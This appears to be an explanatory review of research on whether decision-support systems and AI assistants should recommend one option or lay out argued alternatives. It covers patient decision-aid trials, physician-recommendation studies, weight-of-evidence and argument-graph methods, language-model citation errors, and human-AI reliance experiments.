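In nearly all of these experiments, people had to find the contrary reasons themselves, and many found it hard. Koriat and colleagues dropped 11 of the 66 people asked for a reason against their answer, because those 11 mostly wrote reasons in its favour. An assistant can produce ten objections in seconds. If the backfire that Sanna and colleagues described is real, it should not happen to someone who only reads the objections, because that person never feels the difficulty of finding them.

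But difficulty in thinking of objections can be informative. If an owner who knows the trade well can't think of a second objection to Brook after ten minutes, that is some evidence that Brook is a good choice. Ten objections from an assistant are much less informative if, like an assigned critic, it would have found ten for any supplier. Since arguments seem to push people in whichever direction they point, the greater danger may be that users abandon a good first idea, rather than cling to a poor one. An assistant could restore some of the lost information by saying which objections are serious, or that it found only two worth mentioning.

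Giving people reasons can reduce their bias. Lord and colleagues found that materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious corrected people's bias better than asking them to be fair, as did instructing them to consider the opposite. But Hirt and Markman cite a 1994 study by Derek Koehler in which people who came up with their own hypotheses considered more alternatives, and were less overconfident, than people who evaluated hypotheses they had been given. An assistant's list may therefore be better than the one its user would have written and still leave the user overconfident.

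Practice may also matter. Sellier et al. (2019) found that a game designed to reduce bias through exercises and personal feedback improved people's later decisions in a business case, apparently because they looked less for confirmation of their first idea. Someone who reads an assistant's objections does not practise looking for them.

An assistant can also ask for the user's own objections before adding any the user missed. This resembles cognitive forcing, in which an interface makes people think before they see advice. Asking first would bring out facts that only the user knows, such as the two late deliveries in the autumn.

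For estimates, the order also matters because averaging works best when the two errors are unrelated. If the owner first estimates 2,600 wheels alone and the assistant then estimates 1,800 from the order book, the average of 2,200 draws on two sources of knowledge, much like averaging with another person. If the assistant supplies both the first figure and the case against it, the two estimates are likely to share the assistant's mistakes.

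## Medical trials of decision aids that list options without advising

The debiasing experiments mostly scored people against a correct answer. Many medical choices have no answer that is correct for everyone, because patients with the same disease care about different things. Doctors call these choices preference-sensitive. For example, a man whose prostate cancer has not spread can have surgery or radiation, which may damage his sexual function and bladder control. He can also choose active surveillance, in which doctors keep testing the cancer and treat it only if it gets worse. He then avoids those harms for now but has to live with an untreated cancer.

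Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that set out a patient's options with their benefits, harms and probabilities, and help the patient work out which of these matter most to them. The IPDAS Collaboration, which sets international standards for the aids, specifies in *What are patient decision aids?* that they do not advise people to choose one option over another, and that they prepare patients for a consultation rather than replace it. The collaboration judges a decision by how well it fits the patient's informed and considered values.

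### What the standards mean by balance

*Balancing the presentation of information and options* (Stalmeier, Volk and colleagues, 2012), a chapter published by the collaboration, defines balance strictly, as a complete and neutral account that helps people understand the options without influencing them to favour or reject any. That is a reasonable aim when the options are about equally good, but an honest account of a clearly worse treatment ought to put people off it.

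Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*, describe how 202 voters from 26 countries revised the standards. A change needed 66% agreement within each of four groups: patients, health professionals, policy makers and researchers. An aid must list doing nothing as an option where relevant, and must show good and bad features in a balanced way. Some ways of achieving balance are desirable but not required, including comparing options side by side and giving each probability in both its positive and negative form. Giving both forms matters because an aid could otherwise tilt the choice between two treatments with the same survival rate by reporting that 90% of patients survive one and 10% die after the other.

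The voters also changed describing the uncertainty around probabilities from an essential requirement to a desirable one. That seems a loss, given the evidence in *Known Unknowns* that people neglect what they don't know. Another desirable feature is evidence that undecided patients found the aid balanced. Patients can notice a slanted tone or a very short section, but not a harm the aid omits.

Doctors who list options aloud can also steer the choice. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* describes consultations in which doctors seemed to offer a choice by listing options, but narrowed that choice by hinting at a preference, ruling options out or arguing for one.

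### What 209 trials found

Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, has reviewed decision aids since 2003. Its latest review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions, from heart treatments to cancer screening. The main results, compared with usual care, were:

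| Outcome | Effect of the decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the options | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 |
| Choice that fits informed values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 58 |
| Feeling unclear about one's values | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 21 |
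| Regret | No significant difference | 22 |

As a hypothetical example, if 30 in 100 patients had an accurate idea of the risks under usual care, the ratios imply that about 58 would with an aid. If 25 in 100 left the decision to the clinician under usual care, 18 would with an aid.

The reviewers rated most of this evidence as high-certainty, but rated the evidence on whether choices match patients' values as moderate. That match is the hardest outcome to measure, because researchers must find out what a patient values and then judge which choice fits. The outcome also requires the values to be informed, so part of the improvement may be the gain in knowledge. Patients usually know whether they have received an aid, which could affect their reports of how informed or clear they feel, but is less likely to affect their scores on a knowledge test.

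Although the difference in regret was not significant, the confidence interval runs from 3 points less regret to 0.6 points more, so the aids are unlikely to have increased regret by any amount that matters. The aids also added little time to consultations. Consultations took a minute and a half longer when clinicians used the aid with the patient. Their length did not change significantly when patients read the aid beforehand, although only five small trials measured this.

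The Cochrane review's main limit as evidence about withholding recommendations is its comparison group. The reviewers defined "usual care" as general information, a risk assessment, a summary of clinical guidelines, material on another topic, or nothing. None of these is a recommendation from someone who has considered the patient's case. Many patients in both groups presumably heard a recommendation anyway, since the aids prepare people to see a clinician. The review shows that clear, organised information is better than vague information or none, but an aid that ended with "we suggest surveillance" might teach patients just as much. To measure the effect of leaving out the recommendation, researchers would have to give everyone the same aid and add a recommendation for a random half.

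### Adding a doctor's recommendation

A few experiments with imaginary patients come close to that design. In *The Role of Physicians’ Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002) gave 102 volunteers a web questionnaire with medical scenarios in which one treatment was obviously best for the patient's health. The physician recommended that treatment in some versions, recommended against it in others, and made no recommendation in the rest. Volunteers were less likely to choose the best treatment when the physician recommended against it than when the physician made no recommendation. Having the relevant facts did not fully protect them from the bad advice.

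Following the doctor may have been more reasonable than it looks. If a scenario gives one drug a 90% chance of a cure and another a 70% chance, and the doctor recommends the second, a participant might well suspect that the doctor knows something the scenario leaves out, such as a dangerous interaction with another medicine. There often is such a fact in a clinic, but there is none in a questionnaire, so deferring counts as a mistake there.

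The design also measures only half of the trade-off in the break-even condition, the harm a recommendation does when the adviser is wrong. It can show little of the benefit when the adviser is right, because the best treatment was already obvious and good advice had hardly any room to help. By design, the scenarios left out people who can't work out the answer from the facts, who are the most likely to benefit from a recommendation.

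In *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues (2020) studied a decision with no right answer. They asked 201 people, nearly all students, to imagine a torn knee ligament, for which surgery and physiotherapy work about equally well for most people. The participants read about both treatments and rated their preference from 1 (surgery) to 7 (physiotherapy). They then watched a simulated consultation in which the physician explained both options, said that the choice should depend only on the patient's preference, and recommended one of them.

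The groups had similar preferences beforehand. Afterwards, the average was 3.5 among those whose physician recommended surgery and 5.6 among those whose physician recommended physiotherapy. This difference combines the effects of both recommendations, since there was no group without a recommendation. Meinhardt and colleagues also excluded people who could not remember their physician's recommendation, which may have made the effect look larger than it was.

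Besides affecting the final choice, the recommendation for surgery led people who heard it to rate surgery as a better treatment than the other group did, although both groups had the same information about it. An assistant's recommendation may similarly change how users read the pros and cons listed beside it. Telling people that the decision is theirs, as the physician did, evidently doesn't prevent this.

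It is less clear whether the recommendation did any harm. The two treatments were equally effective, so nobody ended up with a medically worse one, but a recommendation can still lead patients to a treatment that fits their own wishes less well. Participants' certainty and satisfaction rose more when the advice agreed with their earlier attitude. Meinhardt and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Eggeling and colleagues, in which people felt less conflict and more satisfaction after a consultation, whatever the physician recommended.

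### Men with prostate cancer

Imaginary injuries may make people more suggestible than real ones, or less. Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues (2017), in *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions*, followed real patients at four American hospitals for veterans. All the men had received and reviewed one of two decision aids. They then said which treatments they thought they might have if they turned out to have cancer. The researchers recorded the men's later appointments with urologists, scored what the urologists recommended, and checked medical records to see what happened. For the 211 men whose treatment they could analyse, the results were:

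| Urologist's strongest recommendation | Men who had surgery or radiation |
|---|---|
| Surgery or radiation | 97 of 118 (82%) |
| Neutral | 14 of 56 (25%) |
| Active surveillance | 2 of 37 (5%) |

Unlike the men's initial preferences, the urologists' recommendations predicted which treatment the men received, even after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age and how aggressive the tumour looked under the microscope.

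This was not an experiment, so something else that came up in the appointments could have influenced both the recommendation and the treatment. The men had also stated their preferences before they knew they had cancer, and a diagnosis is a good reason to reconsider them. But the recommendations were unrelated to the men's earlier preferences, their anxiety about cancer or their interest in sex. Urologists discussed that interest in fewer than 15% of appointments, although it bears directly on whether surgery is worthwhile. Their advice may have been medically sound, but they could not have tailored it to values they hadn't asked about.

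The results suggest that reading a balanced account first gives limited protection against the influence of a later recommendation. They can't show that the aids were useless, because every man in the study had one. The same limited protection may apply when a person reads an assistant's argued alternatives and then asks which one it would pick.

Treatment recommendations also depend on which doctor gives them. In the Urology Times interview *Study results point to a need for shared decision making*, Fagerlin describes a study in which urologists and radiation oncologists saw the same patients but tended to recommend different treatments, with urologists more likely to recommend surgery. A patient who sees only one specialist gets advice that sounds specific to his case but partly reflects the specialist's training.

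Patients may not notice any of this. A later study, reported in Urology Times' *Study shows physician recommendations drive prostate cancer treatment decisions*, again found that recommendations predicted treatment and patients' types of preference did not. It also found that the men were highly satisfied and felt little conflict. Their physicians may have taken their wishes into account in ways the researchers' categories missed, or people may be satisfied with a confident recommendation whether or not it suits them.

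### Whether people want to be told what to do

The finding that people prefer information to a recommendation comes from studies in which students imagined making decisions. Dalal and Bonaccio used policy capturing, in which each participant rates many made-up situations and the researchers work out how much each feature of a situation affects the ratings. According to Jarrett (2010), in *How to give advice*, students in the first study imagined a friend advising them on decisions such as which job to apply for, and said how satisfied they would be. They welcomed every kind of advice, including sympathy.

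The second study asked students about an expert's advice on where to put a new shop, how to lay off staff and how to invest an inheritance. They especially welcomed a recommendation on the investment. Consulting a doctor, or an assistant that the user believes to be expert, is more like asking an expert than asking a friend. Dalal and Bonaccio suggested giving information along with a recommendation, not in place of one.

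Patients most often want to share the decision with their doctor. *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded* (Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues, 2020) pooled four surveys of 7,169 men. About 62% wanted to decide together with their doctor, 32% wanted an active role and 5% a passive one. In a review that Meinhardt and colleagues cite, patients preferred shared decisions in 71% of the studies from 2000 to 2012, compared with 50% of earlier ones.

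Both sides can cite these figures. Very few of the men wanted to hand the decision over, but two thirds wanted the doctor to take part, which is difficult for a doctor who won't offer an opinion. The survey questions were about who should decide, not whether the doctor should give advice. A man who insists on making the final choice may still want to know what his urologist would do.

Interviews show more directly why patients value advice. In *What Affects Treatment Underuse in Multiple Myeloma in the United States*, people with this blood cancer named their specialists' recommendations as a main influence on their decisions. Many were confident in the advice because they trusted the person giving it. One patient did not much question a doctor's recommendation against a transplant, partly because it agreed with what the patient had already read. Whether patients followed advice depended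 on honesty and on how well the advice matched their preferences.

Clinicians object that withholding advice can abandon the patient. A frightened patient with no medical training who asks "what would you do?" may hear "it's up to you" as a refusal to help. The doctor has seen hundreds of similar cases, while the patient has to weigh unfamiliar risks alone in the week of a diagnosis. Peter Ubel, who worked on both the 2002 experiment and the prostate study, has also written in favour of advising. His paper *What should I do, doc?* (2002) discusses the psychological benefits of physicians' recommendations. In an interview with The Hospitalist about the prostate results, he called recommendations an essential part of the discussion but doubted that doctors often make them well.

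One of the researchers who showed how strongly recommendations influence people concluded that doctors should give better recommendations. The prostate results fit this conclusion, since the clearest fault there was that urologists advised patients without asking what they cared about. Meinhardt and colleagues are more cautious about recommending. They suggest that physicians who want to share a decision might make no recommendation, or might learn the patient's preference before deciding whether to make one.

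A doctor who waited could say, for example, that surveillance looks better for a man who cares most about his sex life and could tolerate the uncertainty. The patient could then see which value the advice depends on, and reject the advice by saying that the doctor has misjudged what he cares about. An assistant could likewise ask the bicycle maker how much a late delivery would hurt before recommending Aldine or Brook.

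## How AI systems generate and weigh arguments

The people who write a medical decision aid can spend months checking its pros and cons against trial results. An AI system has to produce arguments for each new case. Depending on how the system produces it, a "pro" may be a number calculated from past cases, a node in a graph of linked arguments, or a sentence written by a language model.

### Weight of evidence

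The house-price display that Le and colleagues tested used weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h*, such as "this house sells at a high price", and a fact *x* about the house, the weight is

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)]

with natural logarithms. A fact that is twice as common among high-priced houses as among the others has a weight of log 2, or 0.69, in favour of "high". A negative weight counts against the hypothesis, and a weight of zero means that the fact makes no difference. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted the measure to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. They point out how it fits Bayes' rule:

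log odds of *h* after learning *x* = log odds before + woe(*h* | *x*)

Le and colleagues add up the weights to combine several facts. They also grade each weight on a seven-step scale. Weights between −1.15 and 1.15 are not significant. Outside that range, evidence in either direction is substantial up to a magnitude of 2.3, strong up to 4.61 and decisive above that. At these cut-offs, the fact is about 3, 10 or 100 times as likely on one side as on the other.

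Suppose a house is well built, old and in a popular area, and that low, medium and high prices are equally likely at the start. The table gives invented figures for how common each fact is at each price, with its weight for that price in brackets:

| Fact | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well built | 10% (−1.39) | 30% (0) | 50% (+0.92) |
| Old | 50% (+0.92) | 30% (0) | 10% (−1.39) |
| Popular area | 10% (−1.39) | 30% (0) | 50% (+0.92) |
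| Total weight | −1.86 | 0 | +0.45 |

For example, 50% of high-priced houses are well built, compared with an average of 20% across the other two groups, and the natural log of 50/20 is 0.92.

"High" has the largest total. Le and colleagues write that the option with the largest total is the best prediction when all the options start out equally likely. This is true for two options if the facts are independent, but not always for three. If the facts are independent within each price group, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of medium-priced houses have all three, compared with 2.5% of high-priced and 0.5% of low-priced ones. The house is therefore most likely to be medium (47%), then high (44%), then low (9%). The total for "medium" compares medium-priced houses with a mixture of low- and high-priced ones. Each fact is equally common in both groups, so the display shows no evidence for "medium", even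 though the combination of all three facts is rarer in the mixture.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues explain predictions by ruling out options in stages, for instance by first comparing viral with bacterial diseases and then flu with the other viruses. That method would help here, because once "low" is ruled out, the three weights for "medium" against "high" are −0.51, +1.10 and −0.51, which add up to +0.08 and correctly favour "medium".

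The grades lose information too. In the table, "high" has one substantial mark against it and none in its favour, because 0.92 falls short of the cut-off. Yet the two favourable facts together weigh 1.83, which would count as substantial. Users who compare marks instead of totals will miss this, much like intelligence analysts who mark evidence only as consistent or inconsistent.

Adding the weights also assumes that no fact repeats another. The six features that Le and colleagues used included construction quality and kitchen quality, which are probably correlated. If a good kitchen added no information beyond good construction, but each had a weight of 0.92, the display would multiply the odds by 2.5 twice. The exact calculation avoids this by computing each weight given the facts already counted, so a repeated fact gets a weight of zero. The order in which the system counts the two facts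 then determines which one gets the weight.

A weight also leaves out how likely the hypothesis was to begin with. Suppose a symptom is 100 times as common in people with a certain disease as in everyone else, which is borderline "decisive" evidence. If the disease affects one person in 1,000, someone with the symptom still has only about a 9% chance of having it. Le and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing their data so that each price was equally common, but few real questions have equally likely answers. Seven of the ten machine-learning practitioners whom Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed struggled with starting probabilities.

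Le and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the importance the user gives the feature, so a doctor looking at a photograph of a mole could set the weight of "dense hair" to zero. Users can't correct the model behind the weights as easily. When a model is a black box, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate the weights from its predictions, not from the true outcomes, so a mistaken model will produce precise-looking evidence for its mistakes.

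The method suits questions with a fixed set of answers and thousands of similar past cases. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) applied it to photographs of skin lesions and found that about seven visual features were enough to match the accuracy of a model that used 2,048. The method is less suited to the bicycle maker's choice between Aldine and Brook, because the bicycle maker has no comparable archive of past contracts.

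### Argument graphs

An argument graph can work without past cases. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no experiment, proposes graphs as a better basis for evaluative AI than weight of evidence. Every hypothesis and piece of evidence is a node with a starting weight between 0 and 1. Weighted links show which nodes support or attack which others, and a formula computes every node's final strength. One advantage is that evidence can attack other evidence, as when someone answers an objection.

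There are several formulas. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, use one called DF-QuAD. It merges the supporters of a node, with strengths *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, into a single force *S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…, and merges the attackers into *A* in the same way. A node with starting weight *t* then has the strength

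*t* + (1 − *t*)(*S* − *A*) if support is at least as strong as attack

*t* − *t*(*A* − *S*) if attack is stronger

Suppose both suppliers start with a score of 0.5. Aldine's saving of £10,000 supports it with a strength of 0.6, and its single factory attacks it with a strength of 0.5, so Aldine ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.55. Brook's ten-day delivery supports it with a strength of 0.7, and its higher price attacks it with a strength of 0.5, so Brook ends at 0.60 and ranks first.

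But the owner knows that Aldine keeps spare wheels in a separate warehouse, and adds this to the graph as an attack of 0.4 on the objection about the factory. That objection drops to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.30, Aldine rises to 0.65, and the ranking reverses. Researchers call a system contestable when users can challenge its conclusions in this way. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) gives another example, in which the system judged a claim false until a user added one supporting argument. It also proves that under DF-QuAD, strengthening a point in favour of a conclusion can never weaken the conclusion.

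ArgEval, a system by Dejl and colleagues, applies a doctor's corrections to future cases. A language model reads clinical guidelines for glioblastoma (an aggressive brain tumour), lists the treatments, and builds a general graph of arguments for and against each one. Some arguments have conditions, such as a limit on how poorly the patient is functioning. For each patient, the system drops the arguments whose conditions don't hold and computes the strengths of the rest. When a doctor corrects an argument, the change applies to every later patient to whom the argument is relevant, so a bad correction can spread as quickly as a good one.

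The main weakness of these graphs is that their numbers have no agreed meaning. An analyst can use records to check a weight of evidence, but not to check whether a single factory deserves a score of 0.5 or 0.3. In ArgEval, a language model estimates these scores. The explanation is faithful to the calculation because the final strengths follow exactly from the graph, but the model's initial estimates may be poor.

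The choice of formula also affects the result. If an option starts at 0.5 and has one supporting argument with a strength of 0.6, its final strength is 0.80 under both DF-QuAD and QuAD, an older formula that *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) uses. Adding an objection with a strength of zero leaves the DF-QuAD result at 0.80 but lowers the QuAD result to 0.65, because QuAD averages in a separate score whenever there is an objection. In an example from *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026), two variants of one formula give the same argument different strengths, 0.5 and 0.36.

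### Whether a ranking is a verdict

Yin and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a simplified, three-layer medical case. Symptoms and test results, such as a high fever or a positive PCR test, support or attack diagnoses such as viral pneumonia, bacterial pneumonia and asthma. The diagnoses support or attack treatments, so each diagnosis is both a hypothesis about the symptoms and evidence about what to do. Every node starts with a strength of 0.5, and every link has the full weight of 1. The computed strengths are 0.40 for antiviral drugs, 0.40 for antibiotics and 0.31 for a bronchodilator, which opens the airways.

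They describe the ranking as the system's preferences and "not as a final decision". But a doctor in a hurry can read the top line of a ranking as a recommendation, and it would be hard to say how the two differ. Here the tie does leave a choice between two treatments, but it depends on placeholder weights. With weights from a real patient, two options will seldom score exactly the same, so almost every ranking will have a single top option. In practice, ArgEval uses the same kind of calculation to recommend treatments.

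A bare ranking, like a bare verdict, makes close calls look settled, since scores of 0.401 and 0.400 produce the same order as 0.9 and 0.1. It also hides that all three treatments finished below their starting weight, which suggests that the evidence counted against each on balance. The order may also be sensitive to small changes. In the supplier example, before the owner mentioned the warehouse, lowering the strength of "ten-day delivery" from 0.7 to 0.6 would have erased Brook's lead. Yin and colleagues list stability under small changes as a requirement, but say it is unclear whether existing formulas meet it.

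A designer who wants argued alternatives could keep the graph and leave out the ranking, or treat options within some margin as tied. The user could still change the links and see how a single option's strength changes. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) go further in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, with an algorithm that finds link weights that give an option the strength a user wants it to have. They tested it on artificial graphs, not on people. An owner who had already settled on Aldine could use it to manufacture a justification, or to find out how little they would have to care about late deliveries for Aldine to come out ahead. The second use is close to what Emshoff and Mitroff asked managers to do with an existing strategy.

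### Pros and cons written by language models

Most people who ask an assistant for pros and cons get text without calculated weights or a graph, and the prompt largely determines its form. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models the facts of 15 legal disputes and had each model write five arguments for each side. A second version of the prompt also included the arguments from the actual case. Appeal judges had split on all the disputes, so both sides had some merit. Many everyday questions are more one-sided, and a model that must find five arguments for a hopeless option will pad the list with weak ones.

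A more cautious design has the language model reword findings that another program has produced. *An approach to Evaluative AI through Large Language Models*, by Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, describes one such system, called EADS. A classifier scores every possible category, and three explanation programs then rate how much each feature counts towards each category, on a scale from −1 to +1. In the paper's demonstration, a feature rated above 0.1 was a pro, one rated below −0.1 was a con, and anything between was neutral. The language model puts these results into words and answers the user's questions about one category at a time. Ermellino and colleagues checked fifty inputs and found no invented content, although a sample of that size could miss a true rate as high as 6%. EADS also reports how far the three explanation programs agree, but they all explain the same classifier, so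 they can agree fully even when it is wrong.

Models cite sources much less accurately when they write from memory. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that models cited in their exam answers. The models had invented or misquoted 66.9% of the precedents and 14.8% of the laws. Every model had a lower error rate when given the text of the law. The models tested included o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, and newer models may do better.

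AI systems can reach correct conclusions without sound support. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) compared eight models on medical hypotheses. The model with the most correct conclusions, 14, supplied only one paper that supported the hypothesis in question, and another reached 12 correct conclusions with no supporting paper. Poor support matters more when an assistant presents argued alternatives than when it gives a recommendation. A fake citation does no harm to someone who follows a correct recommendation, but it may lead someone who has only the arguments to choose wrongly.

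A citation check needs to establish that the source supports the claim, as well as that it exists. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation can still fail to support the claim a model attaches to it, for example because the ruling is out of date or comes from the wrong jurisdiction.

The reason a language model gives for a choice may not be what drove it. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as safety. The models also named the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni fitted a statistical model to earlier choices and used it to estimate which attribute had driven each new one. The statistical model predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute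 the language model named matched the estimated driver only 61% of the time.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. When the statistical model predicts the wrong choice, the driver it picks favours the option that the language model rejected, so a match is hardly possible. Excluding those cases raises the match rate to at most about 76% (61/80.4). In roughly one of four remaining cases, the stated main reason still differed from the estimated one. All the models were small, and the estimate is itself only a reconstruction.

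The same problem can affect evidence that the user supplies. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports that AI agents analysing gene data responded more to reversed evidence when the researchers hid the genes' names. When the names were visible, the agents' prior knowledge apparently overrode the data. An assistant might likewise cite the bicycle maker's order book while arguing from a general belief that small firms should buy cheaply.

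How much this matters depends on what the user does with the reasons. Someone who wants to know why an assistant recommended Aldine needs the reasons that produced the recommendation, but someone deciding between Aldine and Brook mainly needs reasons that are true, relevant and complete, wherever they came from.

The arguments for one option may contain more errors than the arguments for another. In the bar exam study, the models made the fewest citations in criminal procedure, and 41.4% of those were wrong, the highest rate for any subject. If one side of a legal question relies on statutes and the other on precedents, the side that relies on precedents is likely to contain far more invented support. A similar imbalance could arise in a comparison of a famous supplier and an obscure one. The reader would still see two lists of the same length, written in the same confident tone.

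A language model writes each word based on the words before it, so if the case for Aldine comes first, the case for Brook can answer it, but not the reverse. Freedman and Toni guarded against order effects by showing each option first in half of their prompts and by varying the order of the attributes. Their overall pattern held when the order changed. Varying the order protects a study's average result, but a user who asks once gets only one order. An assistant could write the cases twice, with the suppliers swapped, and keep the points that appear both times.

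### Choices that every design involves

The systems described here settle the same practical matters in different ways:

| System | Options | Who proposes them | When the evidence appears | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House-price display | 3 prices | Designers | For all options together | Hidden |
| Skin-lesion app | 7 diagnoses | Designers | When the user selects a diagnosis | None |
| EADS | Every category the classifier knows | Classifier | When the user asks | None |
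| Treatment graph | Any number | Designers, and users can add more | With the ranking | Ranking |
| ArgEval | 9 treatments | Language model, from guidelines | With the recommendation | Shown |

More options mean more to read. Ermellino and colleagues warn that their output can become overwhelming, and with ten options and ten features it would have a hundred entries. Under weight of evidence, the number of options also changes what each fact appears to show. In the house-price example, the age of the house had no weight for "medium" while "low" was an option, but +1.10 once "low" was removed, even though the house was the same. Adding an unlikely third option is therefore not harmless, even if the user never considers it.

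If only the user proposes options, the assistant will never mention a supplier the user hasn't heard of. If only the system proposes them, it controls which options the user considers and omits any that its sources lack. ArgEval, for example, can't argue for a treatment that the guidelines leave out. Letting the user start the list and the assistant add to it avoids both problems but makes the list longer.

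Some commercial chatbots display sources automatically and others only when asked, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds little consensus on which is better. Showing evidence only on request keeps the screen short and lets users follow their own line of thought, but they may ask only about the option they already like. A system could show the strongest point for and against every option and provide the rest on request. A cut-off set too high could hide every point. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that displays only weights above 2 in either direction, which would leave the screen blank for the house in the example.

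**Whether a verdict can follow.** All of these systems could also give a verdict, by picking the option with the largest total or highest strength, or by asking the language model one more question. In a chat, the user can always ask "so which would you pick?", so the designer decides only what comes first and whether the assistant answers. It might answer whenever asked, only after the user has made a provisional choice, or only if it disagrees with that choice. In a graph-based system, the verdict follows from the arguments on the screen, so a user who disagrees can find the link responsible. A language model's verdict may rest on something it never listed. The user can check this by asking which listed points would have to change for the verdict to change, then changing them to see whether it does.

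## Experiments comparing AI evidence for each option with AI recommendations

An AI that can argue for several options can nearly always recommend one, so researchers can keep the AI the same and change only what people see. Several experiments have done roughly this on questions with known answers. In the early ones, researchers always showed a recommendation and added reasons or obstacles that they hoped would help people notice when it was wrong.

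### Experiments that kept the recommendation

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked online workers to classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative, and to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The workers saw an answer recommended by an AI about as accurate as they were, along with its stated confidence. Some saw only this, while others also saw the reasons for the recommended answer. For reviews, these reasons were highlighted words. Another group saw reasons for both the recommended answer and the AI's second choice, though the AI still recommended only one.

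With about 100 people in each group, giving reasons for two answers worked no better than giving reasons for one, and neither was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence alone. On beer reviews, workers who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people working alone. Reasons for the recommended answer tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. In the pilot study, this effect was weaker when people also saw reasons for the second answer.

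Bansal and colleagues therefore tried a display that included an argument for the second answer only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy didn't rise.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the idea again with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. For the questions on which the model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. About two thirds of the overall gain came from the 38% of questions the model got right.

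Participants also tended to anchor on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. An assistant that lists Aldine before Brook may therefore steer users toward Aldine, even if it isn't designed to. No group saw only one answer, so the experiment can't show how much the second answer contributed.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used cognitive forcing instead. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The results for finding the ingredient were:

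| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over-reliance | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 points, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. On the questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse with forcing than people who had no AI. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and mainly those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited.

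### House prices without the AI's answer

Le and colleagues went further by withholding the AI's answer from some participants. In their main experiment, 302 people saw six facts about each of twelve houses and divided 100 points among a low, a medium and a high price according to how likely they thought each was. One group saw the AI's answer and the weight of evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without a label showing which price it concerned. The hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence for all three prices but no answer.

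| | Answer with its evidence | Unlabelled evidence | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Minutes to finish | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The middle column shows that hiding the AI's answer was enough to reduce over-reliance by about 20 points, but it also more than doubled under-reliance. Showing the evidence for every price preserved the reduction in over-reliance and reversed most of the increase in under-reliance. People who could compare the options apparently still reached many of the AI's right answers, while those given unlabelled evidence often gave up on it and judged from the facts about the house.

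Written explanations from another 95 people support this. For ten of the twelve houses, those who saw evidence for every price cited that evidence more often than the other groups did. They also noticed close calls, such as a house with about equally strong evidence for "low" and "medium", which people could not have seen from a recommendation with evidence for only one price.

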